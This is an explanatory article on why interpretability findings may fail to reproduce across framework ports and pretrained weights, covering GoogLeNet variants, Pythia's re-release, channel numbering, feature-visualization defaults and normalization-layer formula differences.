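# Reproducibility of interpretability findings across framework ports and pretrained weights

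## What does it mean to reproduce an interpretability finding?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. An input, such as an image or a text, passes through a series of layers made up of units. A typical unit multiplies the values it receives by its own set of these numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Interpretability researchers try to establish what these internal values represent and how the network gets from its input to its output. Reproducing such a finding means obtaining it again, and what that involves depends on whether the software, the network or both have changed.

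### Networks, weights and software

A network's architecture is the layout of its layers and operations, and its weights are the numbers set by training. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a body of data. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved during or at the end of training. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

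Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a "model instance" by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Under this definition, two networks that start from different random parameters are different instances, even if they behave alike. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers with the same architecture and dataset but different random initial parameters. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%, but similar accuracy doesn't establish whether the unit with a given number does the same job in all four networks.

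A framework is the software in which a network is written and run, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, and a port is a reimplementation of a model or an analysis tool in another framework. If arithmetic were exact, the same architecture with the same weights would compute the same function in every framework, but computers round, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, in standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. This is one reason PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a computer's main processor and its graphics processor, even with identical seeds.

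### The findings at stake

Most findings about image networks are of two kinds, which *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes by the question they answer. A feature visualization shows what a part of the network responds to. The researcher starts from an image of random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the activation of a chosen unit, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Without constraints, this procedure produces high-frequency noise that strongly activates the unit but shows nothing recognizable, so practitioners add constraints, such as shifting or rotating the image slightly before each step. The final image therefore depends on both the network and these settings. An attribution map, or saliency map, scores how much each part of an existing image contributed to an output.

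Most current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and use attention heads to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Interpretability findings commonly assign a role to a head. For example, a previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, while an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the predicted probability of the token that followed it. The evidence for a role is often only the head's attention pattern, which Trott considers necessary but not sufficient to establish what the head does.

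Findings about circuits are larger claims. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weights that connect them. Each feature is a unit or a weighted combination of units in a layer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a looser usage, in which a circuit is a collection of components responsible for some behaviour, though not necessarily the smallest such collection.

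Researchers find circuits by changing activations inside the network. Ablation sets an activation to zero, or to its average, to test whether the behaviour breaks. Activation patching is more selective. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence, overwriting one layer's activations with the saved ones, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this layer by layer locates the components that handle the landmark, because the two sentences differ only in the landmark.

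The result of activation patching can depend on the direction of the patch. Copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether they are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a small hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run identifies both the head and the neuron, but patching clean activations into the corrupted run identifies only the neuron, because the head's contribution is useless while "Peace" is still missing. Two teams with the same network and faultless software could therefore publish different circuits if they patched in different directions, so a reproduction has to repeat the original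 measurement as well as reach the same conclusion.

Single units often respond to unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features, hoping that each feature has one meaning. The SAE has its own weights and seed, so a claim about a numbered SAE feature depends on two trained networks and may no longer hold if either is retrained.

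### Same or different code, same or different weights

The vocabulary for repeating a study is unsettled. In ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the Association for Computing Machinery interchanged its own definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage outside computing. The Turing Way, a handbook of research practice, avoids some of the confusion with a grid that asks separately whether the data and the analysis have changed, and Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, adopted the same grid for machine learning. The object of an interpretability study is a trained network, so weights can take the place of data:

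| | Original code | Port |
|---|---|---|
| **Original weights** | reproducible | robust |
| **Same architecture, other weights** | replicable | generalisable |

Both entries in the top row are same-weights reproductions. Testing a finding on other weights is cross-checkpoint replication.

If a finding fails to reproduce with the same code and weights, the failure points to something uncontrolled or unrecorded, such as a random choice in the analysis, a software version or the hardware. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) reran one configuration of an analysis of GPT-2, a small language model, with the same code on a different graphics processor. Several of their detection scores moved by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute this to a matrix decomposition and an optimization step whose results vary with the hardware, and they report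 such results only as averages over many configurations. A successful rerun is modest evidence for a finding, because it repeats any mistakes in the code. For that reason, Pineau and colleagues see significant value in rewriting an algorithm from its published description.

A port that uses the original weights should match the original program's output up to rounding. A larger difference means that the two programs compute different things, because of a bug or an undocumented setting such as the scaling of the input image. The difference alone does not show which program is wrong, and sometimes it is the original. A parity test checks for such differences directly by comparing the two implementations numerically on identical weights and inputs. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran one on a rewritten tool for cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that span several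 layers. All 90 of the top-ranked features compared matched those of the reference implementation, with a largest relative error of about one part in a million. A parity test is most informative on a single pass through the network, because a long optimization can amplify rounding differences into visibly different pictures.

Running the original code on different weights rules out software differences as the reason for a changed result. If the analysis is stable and the finding disappears, the finding was specific to one checkpoint rather than a property of the architecture. But if rerunning the analysis on the original weights already shifts a score by 0.2, a shift of 0.2 on new weights is no evidence that the networks differ. How the new weights were trained also matters, because changing the seed is a much smaller step than changing the training data. If several things change at once,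 a failure to reproduce the finding doesn't show which change caused it.

That problem is at its worst when the code and the weights change together. Write R(c, w) for the result of running code c on weights w, and c′ and w′ for the port and the new weights. Then

R(c′, w′) − R(c, w) = [R(c′, w) − R(c, w)] + [R(c′, w′) − R(c′, w)].

The first bracket is the effect of the port on the original weights, and the second is the effect of the new weights under the port. A study that changes both at once measures only their sum. A faulty port applied to two networks that behave identically can produce the same number as a perfect port applied to two networks that differ. Agreement is also ambiguous, because the brackets can cancel. The Turing Way warns that a run with new software on new data does not by itself make a result general. Running the port on the original weights, R(c′, w), separates the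 two terms.

Sometimes only the original laboratory can repeat an experiment on the same model. Researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, because altering certain transcoder features changed the rhyme only when they intervened at the line break before the line. Both the model and the transcoder are proprietary. Jacopin tried the intervention on four much smaller open models with open transcoders, so the architecture changed as well. The intervention again worked at only one position, but that position was at the end of the prompt, next to the rhyme word, rather than at the line break. Small models may not plan, or the open transcoders may not capture the planning. A software fault was also possible, since Jacopin's earlier code had read activations at the wrong hook (a named point in a model where activations can be read) and produced a false finding.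 Jacopin concludes that planning at the line break was "not recovered", which is weaker than a refutation and about as much as such a design can support.

### Claims about an index, a function and an algorithm

Whether a finding should survive also depends on what it claims. Some findings identify a unit by its index, as in "Unit 476 of this layer detects X." (In an image network, a unit, also called a channel, is one filter applied at every position of the image.) The tutorial for Lucid, a TensorFlow library for feature visualization, visualizes channel 476 of a layer called mixed4a in InceptionV1. The instructions for Lucent, the PyTorch port of Lucid, start with the same channel number and layer name in Lucent's own copy of InceptionV1, which makes sense only if the port has kept the numbering. Another Lucent tutorial uses channel 476 of a layer called inception4a, where the number has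 its original meaning only if the renamed layer has the original weights.

A claim about a function is that some unit detects X, without specifying which unit. For example, Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. The universality hypothesis extends this kind of claim to networks in general. Trott treats shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and as one of five ways in which they can correspond.

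A claim about an algorithm also describes how the network computes X. Olah and colleagues report that in InceptionV1, a curve detector receives strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors at each point along its curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. They set the weights by hand in this pattern and obtained units that behaved much like the learned ones.

Two networks can compute the same function with different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work had found networks that treat the numbers as angles and add the angles. The paper finds that structurally similar networks can tend to use a different method, which works from the average of two points on the circle, and that the method used changes sharply with the networks' width and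 the strength of their attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that, at a more abstract level, both types carry out the same procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Both results can be right, because whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends on the level of description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) specifies the level by saying that two networks share an interpretation if a single explicit program is a valid causal abstraction of both. This means roughly that changing a step of the program predicts the effect of the matching change inside each network.

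### Why an index need not survive retraining

A network with two hidden units is enough to show why the address is the fragile part. Let the inputs be the brightness of a left pixel, x₁, and of a right pixel, x₂, and let each hidden unit replace negative sums by zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = 3h₁ + 5h₂.

Unit 1 detects "left brighter than right", and unit 2 the reverse. For x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1 the activations are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0, and the output is y = 9. Now swap the units, each with its incoming weights (the ones applied to the pixels) and its outgoing weight (3 or 5):

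h₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = 5h₁ + 3h₂.

The same input now gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 3, but the output is still y = 9. The two networks give the same output on every other input too, because the swap only changes the order of a sum. The claim that unit 1 detects "left brighter than right" is now false, but it is still true that some unit detects it, and the account of how the network computes it is still correct.

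*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states that reordering a hidden layer's units leaves the output unchanged if each unit keeps its incoming weights, its outgoing weights and its bias, a constant added to its sum. The channels of an image network can be reordered in the same way, as *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes. The first layer of Li and colleagues' networks has 96 channels, so it has 96! equivalent orderings, about 10¹⁵⁰. Training from random weights does not favor any of them, so a match at number 476 after retraining would be a coincidence. An attention head's number within its layer is also arbitrary, as Trott points out, but this argument does not show that the choice of layer is arbitrary.

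A port, however, copies each weight to its corresponding place, so unit 476 must remain unit 476 and respond to the same inputs. In the small network, a port that swapped the incoming weights but not the outgoing ones would return 15 instead of 9, and comparing outputs would reveal the error. A port that swapped both would still return 9 and pass, even though every claim that identifies a unit by its index would be wrong. A parity test for interpretability therefore has to compare hidden activations as well as outputs.

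Retraining calls for a different kind of comparison, which needs a rule for pairing units across the two networks. Li and colleagues ran their networks on the same images and paired units whose activations were correlated. They used correlation because it ignores scale. For units like those above, scale is as arbitrary as order, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the output unchanged. The freedom to reorder and rescale units explains why indices change, but it doesn't guarantee that every unit has a partner. Whether functions and algorithms survive retraining must be tested experimentally.

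## Are two pretrained models with the same name the same network?

A unit's number refers to the same unit only if the weights are the same, so anyone checking a published finding first needs the network it was based on. Researchers usually download pretrained weights by name rather than retrain the network, but names such as GoogLeNet and Pythia-160M have referred to different weights in different libraries or on different dates.

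### Four networks called GoogLeNet

GoogLeNet is an image classifier that Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. It is also called InceptionV1, after its building block, the Inception module, which sends its input through four parallel branches and joins their outputs into one numbered list of channels. *Zoom In* and the other circuits articles in the online journal Distill study the version of InceptionV1 that comes with Lucid. This network predates batch normalization, a technique that makes deep networks easier to train. During training, a batch-normalization layer gives each channel a standard average and spread across the current batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift.

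Lucid's tutorial loads the weights from a file and does not identify who trained them. A Google repository called *Inception* holds a pretrained reference network for the paper, and Lucid's file may have the same origin.

The version for Caffe, a framework developed at Berkeley, is better documented. According to Caffe's list of models, Sergio Guadarrama trained its GoogLeNet "almost exactly as described" in the paper. The model's notes, reprinted in *caffemodel2-bvlc-googlenet* (2017), present it as a replication and list the differences. Guadarrama left out some of the random changes to lighting, scale and aspect ratio in the training images, drew the starting weights from a different distribution, and used a schedule of 60 passes through the data instead of 250. BVLC GoogLeNet, named after the Berkeley laboratory, is therefore a separately trained network. Chainer, another framework, supplies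 the BVLC weights under the name GoogLeNet.

Google also released another version. In *Improving Inception and Image Classification in TensorFlow*, Alemi (2016) announced checkpoints for several image classifiers alongside TF-Slim, a TensorFlow library. In *Supplementary Material for “Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?”*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019) note that TF-Slim's Inception v1 uses batch normalization and that the library's models differ in minor ways from the published ones. Later version numbers are also ambiguous, since TF-Slim's "Inception v2" is not the network that Szegedy and colleagues call Inception v2.

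Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, has a GoogLeNet too. PyTorch's documentation page *googlenet* describes the model's weights as "ported from the original paper", but a paper contains no weights. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* also shows batch normalization after every convolution (the operation that applies a filter across the image). Before torchvision added the model, Nam Vo had asked for the original network in the PyTorch forum thread *Where is pretrained GoogLeNet model*, to make a fair comparison with published results. One developer replied that "we could never reproduce original googlenet". After the model was added, Vo (2019) asked why it had batch-normalization layers if it followed the original.

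Up to version 0.12, a comment in PyTorch's code labelled the weights "GoogLeNet ported from TensorFlow". The comment does not name a TensorFlow file, but the reported accuracies are consistent with TF-Slim's. Torchvision's network classifies 69.778% of test images correctly on ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. The *googlenet-v1-tf* page for OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained networks, lists 69.81% for a TensorFlow GoogLeNet, and Kornblith and colleagues report 69.8% for TF-Slim's.

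Accuracy alone is weak evidence, but the input scaling also matches. Torchvision's standard preprocessing turns a red value p between 0 and 1 into (p − 0.485)/0.229. Torchvision's GoogLeNet then multiplies the result by 0.229/0.5 and adds (0.485 − 0.5)/0.5, which leaves (p − 0.5)/0.5. The TensorFlow network in OpenVINO's collection takes inputs scaled the same way, with 127.5 subtracted from each pixel value between 0 and 255 and the result divided by 127.5.

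In each of GoogLeNet's nine Inception modules, one branch should have filters covering 5 × 5 positions, but torchvision's cover 3 × 3, which its developers call a "known bug" in a comment. For each pair of input and output channels, the smaller filter has 9 weights instead of 25. The layer sizes in torchvision's code give 23,808 such pairs, so the smaller filters remove 16 × 23,808 = 380,928 weights. OpenVINO's *googlenet-v1* lists 6.999 million parameters (learned numbers) for the Caffe network and 6.619 million for the TensorFlow one, a difference of 0.380 million that almost exactly matches this reduction. Torchvision very probably inherited the bug along with the weights, and its code could not load those weights if the filter size were corrected.

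| Network | Who trained it | Batch normalization | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid's InceptionV1 | Unstated in the tutorial | No | Unstated | Unstated |
| BVLC GoogLeNet | Sergio Guadarrama | No | 6.999 million | 68.9% |
| TF-Slim's Inception v1 | Google | Yes | 6.619 million | 69.8% |
| Torchvision's GoogLeNet | Probably Google, through TF-Slim | Yes | 6.625 million | 69.8% |

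Lucid's and torchvision's networks differ in architecture as well as in weights, so comparing them is a looser test than retraining one architecture with a new seed. Lucid's network has 5 × 5 filters where torchvision's has 3 × 3 filters, which cannot hold the same 25 weights. The batch-normalization layers alone would not prove that the weights differ, because after training such a layer only applies a fixed scale and shift, which a programmer could set to leave every value unchanged.

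### Channel 476 in two networks

Lucid and Lucent both use channel 476 of mixed4a as their first example. A comment in another Lucid notebook describes this channel as "art". The Lucent tutorial that visualizes "inception4a:476" uses a different network, torchvision's GoogLeNet, which it introduces as InceptionV1.

The number 476 is a position in the joined list of channels. In torchvision's code, inception4a has 512 channels. The first branch supplies channels 0 to 191, the second 192 to 399, the third 400 to 447, and the fourth 448 to 511. Channel 476 is therefore the 29th of 64 channels in the fourth branch, which takes the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood and then computes weighted sums across the input channels. If Lucid's network joins its branches in the same order, the shared number guarantees only that its channel 476 comes from the same kind of branch.

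Within that branch, the 64 positions are interchangeable before training, as hidden units are in general. Torchvision's network may not have learned a counterpart of Lucid's "art" channel. Even if it learned an exact one in the same branch, the probability of finding it at number 476 would be only 1 in 64.

Channel 476 exists in both networks, so the tutorial runs without an error and produces a picture, and nothing in the software reveals the substitution. This picture and Lucid's show unrelated units, so a user who compares them might wrongly blame Lucent's image optimization or conclude that the "art" channel failed to replicate. Running Lucent on Lucid's weights would test the port, and searching torchvision's network for a channel that responds to the same images would test the finding.

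The same problem affects any finding about numbered units in GoogLeNet. For example, Network Dissection, an MIT project that labels units with visual concepts, uses MIT CSAIL's Caffe network definition, *googlenet imagenet.prototxt*, which has an older kind of normalization layer instead of batch normalization. A label the project assigns to a unit in such a network cannot be transferred to the unit with the same number in torchvision's GoogLeNet.

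### Pythia's new names and new weights

A language model's weights can also change while its name and the library stay the same. Pythia is a suite of language models that the research group EleutherAI designed for studying how models develop during training. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints for each model. The paper *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) documents two changes made after the first release.

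On January 20, 2023, Pythia's developers renamed the models so that the sizes in their names included the parameters that convert tokens into activations and activations back into token predictions. The 19M model became 70M, 125M became 160M, and 1.3B became 1.4B. On March 31, 2023, they overwrote the public models with retrained versions. "Pythia-160M" in February was therefore the same network as "Pythia-125M" in early January, but a different network from "Pythia-160M" in April.

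The retraining was meant to make the suite more consistent. Three sizes (160M, 410M and 1.4B) had originally processed 4 million tokens per training step, and the new runs used 2 million for every size. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, had fallen to zero by the end of training in the two largest models. In the new runs it fell only to a tenth of its maximum, as it already had for the other models. These changes affected five of the eight sizes. All the new runs also used Flash Attention, a faster way of computing attention, and saved extra checkpoints from the first 512 steps.

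Biderman and colleagues did not expect the changes to affect their findings significantly, and they repeated all their analyses on the new models to confirm this. The reruns are good evidence for their own results, which are all about model behavior, namely memorized text, gender bias and the effect of how often a term appears in the training data. They don't show that a particular attention head or unit kept its role, so a finding about a numbered head in the first release needs retesting on the second.

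The original weights remain available under a separate "v0" label, so researchers can still repeat an early experiment on the same network if they know which release it used. A paper's publication date is only a hint, because a paper from May 2023 could easily use weights downloaded in February. Besides the size and release, researchers need to know the training data, because EleutherAI trained each size once on its full text collection and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Models trained on the reduced copy have the suffix "deduped". To identify the network fully, researchers also need the training step and, for later Pythia runs, the seed.

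### Short names and movable labels

Software often adds its own model names to the publisher's. TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading and changing activations in language models, has long accepted short aliases such as "gpt2" and "gpt-neo-125M". According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), the library's new loading system still accepts these aliases but issues a warning. The preferred name is the full identifier from Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights. For "gpt2", that is "openai-community/gpt2". Larson plans to remove the short aliases in the next major version.

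The full identifier is better because it specifies a publisher and a repository instead of relying on a lookup inside TransformerLens. It also helps readers, because GPT-2 is a family of four models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. But it does not specify a revision of the repository, and the Pythia models show that a publisher can replace the contents without changing the address. Overwriting a model is more dangerous than removing an alias, because an old notebook that uses "gpt2" will stop with an error, whereas one that loads an overwritten model will run and return different results.

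Torchvision's labels have similar limits. For GoogLeNet, PyTorch offers ordinary weights and a quantized set, which stores each weight in 8 bits. Both use the same architecture, but the lower precision slightly changes the activations. The labels "IMAGENET1K_V1" and "DEFAULT" currently both load the ordinary weights, but a script that uses "DEFAULT" would load different ones if PyTorch reassigned that label.

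Even a label with a version number can point to a new file. The Linux distribution Debian keeps copies of old torchvision releases. In its copy of release 0.14.1, the label "IMAGENET1K_FBGEMM_V1" in *googlenet.py* points to a file of quantized weights whose name ends in c00238cf. In its copy of release 0.21.0, the same label points to a file whose name ends in c81f6644. These endings come from hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. The different hashes show that the files differ, but the weights may still be the same, because saving identical weights in a new format also changes the hash.

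### A record that identifies a network

Researchers can prevent these confusions by recording the source of the weights, the revision, the file hash, the preprocessing and the training recipe. The source should include the publisher and the exact repository or download address, since "InceptionV1" could mean any of the networks in the table. The revision identifies one saved state of the repository's files, such as a commit on Hugging Face. For a model with many checkpoints, the record also needs the training step.

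A hash protects against files that change without notice. The loading code for torchvision's ordinary GoogLeNet file, googlenet-1378be20.pth, compares the "1378be20" in the name with a hash of the downloaded file, so a replaced or damaged file causes an error. Preprocessing also belongs in the record because it can turn the same image into different inputs to the first layer. For example, the Caffe network takes color channels in the order blue, green, red, while torchvision's takes them in the order red, green, blue.

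Two networks with the same name are likely to differ more when their training recipes differ, and this can decide the outcome of a study. Kornblith and colleagues tested whether ImageNet accuracy predicts how useful a network's features are for other image datasets by training simple classifiers on the features of 16 networks. The correlation was 0.99 for networks they had trained themselves, but only 0.37 and not statistically significant for public checkpoints of nominally the same architectures. They had trained their own networks without several common techniques, such as randomly switching off units, because they found that these techniques made the features less useful for other datasets.

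Guadarrama's notes on BVLC GoogLeNet include a file hash, the Caffe revision, the number of training steps and every known departure from the GoogLeNet paper. Lucid's tutorial gives none of these for the network that the Distill articles are based on. A hash published today would identify Lucid's file exactly, but not a PyTorch copy, because converting the weights to another format changes the hash even if every value stays the same. A parity test is needed to show that a converted network is still the original.

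## How can moving a vision tool to another framework change its pictures?

Porting a vision tool can change its feature visualizations even when the weights are copied perfectly, because the port can also change the objective, the way the software stores the image, the random transformations or the preprocessing. Lucent, the PyTorch port of Lucid, is a convenient example because its defaults are well documented.

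### The objective

The objective is the quantity that the optimization tries to increase. For a channel, Lucent uses the mean activation over all positions in the image. *Feature Visualization* lists several alternatives, including a class's score and the probability that the network computes from all the scores. The easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely, and the article reports better images from optimizing the scores. Torchvision's GoogLeNet returns scores. If another implementation returns probabilities, maximizing output 12 optimizes a different quantity in each.

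A channel also has two versions, one before and one after ReLU, the rule that replaces negative sums with zero. One Lucid notebook targets "mixed4b_pre_relu:452", the version before ReLU. Lucent's example, "inception4a:476", targets the version after it, because every convolution block in PyTorch's GoogLeNet code ends with ReLU. Suppose a channel has sums of 3 and −5 at two positions. Their mean is −1 before ReLU and 1.5 after it. Before ReLU, the optimizer can increase the mean by raising either sum. After ReLU, a small change to the −5 has no effect, so only the first position guides the optimizer, and if every sum is negative, no position does.

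### The numbers behind the image

The simplest way to store an image is as three color values per pixel. By default, Lucent instead stores Fourier coefficients, which specify how much of each wave pattern, from coarse to fine, the image contains. Another function then maps the resulting values into the valid color range. According to Lucent's documentation, storing pixel values directly tends to produce grainy, high-frequency patterns.

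Both versions can describe essentially the same images, but an optimizer step changes the image differently in each. Let a wave pattern's strength in the image be x = sθ, where θ is the number the optimizer adjusts and s is a fixed scale, larger for coarse patterns than for fine ones. If the objective rises at rate g as x increases, it rises at rate sg as θ increases. A plain gradient step of size η therefore changes θ by ηsg and x by ηs²g. With s = 1 for a coarse pattern and s = 0.1 for a fine one, the coarse pattern grows 100 times as fast for the same g.

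This ratio also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a standard optimizer, divides each number's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Adam's first step changes θ by about η regardless of the gradient's size, so x changes by about ηs and the ratio falls from 100 to 10. A port that alters the scaling formula or replaces Adam will favor different patterns.

According to *Feature Visualization*, this kind of rescaling does not move the optima, but it can change which of them the optimizer reaches. The article leaves open whether the rescaling only speeds up the search. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so it may simply have been slow. But with every other constraint switched off, the rescaling still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

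Color needs similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. The original method lets the optimizer work in color coordinates that remove these correlations, as measured in the training images. A port has to copy the measured values as well as the method, and apply them in the right place. Lucent's main image function removes the correlations by default, but the lower-level function that produces valid colors does not, so a user who builds an image from the lower-level parts can skip this step by accident.

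Some ports leave out steps at first. In the forum thread *Feature visualization in the style of Tensorflow Lucid*, a programmer describes porting the technique to fast.ai, a library built on PyTorch. The first version only shifted the image at random. The programmer later added the Fourier and color steps and called the new pictures "mind-blowing". But the new pictures showed whole classes, such as "burrito" and "pizza", while the first version had targeted feature channels, so the change of target may explain part of the improvement.

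Salesforce's *Feature visualization (PyTorch)* is a tutorial for another tool, in which the user has to switch on the Fourier version. When the tutorial switches it on, PyTorch prints a warning that it will remove the Fourier function the tool relies on. A tool can therefore need rewriting even if it stays in the same framework.

### Random transformations and the grey image

Because of the random shifts, rotations and changes of scale before each step, only patterns that survive them can build up. Lucent's defaults differ from the settings behind the images in *Feature Visualization*:

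| Setting | *Feature Visualization* | Lucent's defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 16 pixels, cropped off at the end | 12 pixels of grey, no cropping step |
| First shift | Up to 16 pixels | Up to 8 pixels |
| Scaling | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Rotation | −5° to 5° | −10° to 10°, with 0° more likely than other angles |
| Second shift | Up to 8 pixels | Up to 4 pixels |
| Steps | 2,560 | 512 |

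The table shows that someone who runs Lucent with its default settings is not repeating the article's procedure. Lucent's defaults use a fifth of the steps and twice the range of rotation, so the picture could differ even on the same network. The table doesn't show that the port introduced these changes, because Lucid's own defaults may already have differed from the article's settings.

Lucent's standard list of transforms pads the image with a plain grey border, but its padding function mirrors the image at the edges by default. A user who rewrites the list and omits the padding mode therefore gets a mirrored border instead of a grey one.

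Removing all the transformations can leave only a grey image, as in the channel 476 example in Lucent's documentation. Starting from a more varied image fixed the problem there. Lucent's developers think the cause is the optimizer failing to find a better image nearby, rather than a bug.

The default starting point makes this plausible. Lucent draws the initial numbers from a distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the function that converts them to valid colors maps zero to mid-grey (0.5). In the pixel version, without color decorrelation, a typical draw shifts a color value by about 0.0025, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. If the target channel is inactive everywhere on this nearly uniform grey image, its activation after the zeroing rule has no gradient, so the optimizer doesn't change the image. The Lucid notebook mentioned above also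 runs without transformations, but it targets the sums before the rule, which still have a gradient when they are negative. Switching Lucent's target to those sums would test this explanation.

Someone checking a published feature could easily misread a grey result as evidence that the unit responds to nothing, when a different random start would have produced a picture.

### What the network receives

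The finished image has color values between 0 and 1, and the software must convert these to the range the model was trained on. For the original TensorFlow InceptionV1, Lucent maps them to the range from −117 to 138. For other models, it applies torchvision's standard normalization unless the user overrides it. In the version of the code quoted in *Note on Feature Visualization*, Lucent selects the conversion by checking whether the model's class is named "InceptionV1". A user who loads the original weights into a class with another name would get the wrong conversion without an error message.

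If images were prepared with torchvision's normalization, the original network would receive an almost uniform grey image whatever the picture showed. This normalization maps red values to a range from about −2.1 to 2.2, which is 58 times narrower than the range the network expects, where zero is a medium grey.

Torchvision's GoogLeNet has a similar switch, transform_input, which converts the input to the scaling used with the TensorFlow weights. The switch turns on automatically when a user requests pretrained weights by name, but is off by default when the user builds the network without them. Anyone who then loads the weight file by hand has to turn the switch on, or the red channel's contrast will be 2.2 times too high. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Question about inception v3 model* describes the same input conversion in a later Inception network.

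Users also make the opposite mistake of skipping normalization. In the thread *Pre-trained googlenet performance dropped when the input image was normalized with imagenet*, a user reports that pretrained GoogLeNet worked better on raw values between 0 and 1 than on normalized ones. With the switch on, however, raw red values reach the first layer between −0.03 and 0.43 instead of between −1 and 1. The user measured how often an attack fooled the network, not its accuracy. Low-contrast images may make the network easier to fool, so the report is poor evidence that raw values are correct.

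Rounding inside the network can also change the pictures. A pooling layer summarizes small neighborhoods of a grid. When these do not fit the grid exactly, the software rounds the output size up or down. Torchvision's GoogLeNet rounds up, which gives grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions per side after its four main pooling layers. If a port rounded down, the same layers would give 55, 27, 13 and 6. The program would still run, because the last layer before the classifier averages over whatever grid remains, but each channel's mean would cover different positions.

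Resizing usually has a milder effect. Lucent's quoted code enlarges images smaller than 224 pixels with the align_corners option, which lines up the centers of the corner pixels instead of the outer edges of the image. In Kornia, a PyTorch library for image geometry, the default for this option differs between functions. When an image is enlarged from 128 to 224 pixels, the two settings sample positions that differ by at most about a fifth of an original pixel and agree at the center. That difference would fail a strict parity test but is unlikely to change what a picture appears to show.

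### One layer with two formulas

The same name can also refer to different calculations in two frameworks. Local response normalization is the older normalization layer in the Caffe version of GoogLeNet used by Network Dissection. It divides each activation by a number that grows with the activity of neighboring channels at the same position. It has no learned weights, so comparing weight files cannot reveal a mistake in it.

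Let a be the activation, n the number of channels in the neighborhood (including its own), and S the sum of their squared activations. The formula in TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.LRN* is

b = a / (k + αS)^β,

while the one in PyTorch's *LocalResponseNorm* is

b = a / (k + (α/n)S)^β.

If five channels all have an activation of 100, with α = 0.0001, k = 1 and β = 0.75, the sum of squares is 50,000. TensorFlow divides each activation by (1 + 5)^0.75, or about 3.83, and returns 26.1. PyTorch divides by (1 + 1)^0.75, or about 1.68, and returns 59.5, which is 2.3 times TensorFlow's output with the same constants.

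The gap grows with the channels' activations. If all five activations are 1 instead of 100, the outputs differ by only 0.03%, so a parity test on inputs that produce small activations could easily miss the error. For very large activations, the ratio between the outputs approaches 5^0.75, or about 3.3. Because this ratio varies, rescaling later weights by a fixed factor can't correct the gap. Feature visualization is especially affected because it pushes activations into the range where the formulas differ most.

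The correct formula is the one the network used in training, and a programmer moving such a layer from TensorFlow to PyTorch can compensate for the difference by multiplying α by n. The neighborhood size also needs converting, because TensorFlow's depth_radius counts the channels on each side, while PyTorch's size counts all of them. A five-channel neighborhood therefore needs a depth_radius of 2. Setting depth_radius to 5 would include 11 channels, and if all of them had an activation of 100, the divisor would rise to 12^0.75, or about 6.4. Relying on the defaults is also risky, because TensorFlow uses α = 1 and β = 0.5, while PyTorch uses α = 0.0001 and β = 0.75.

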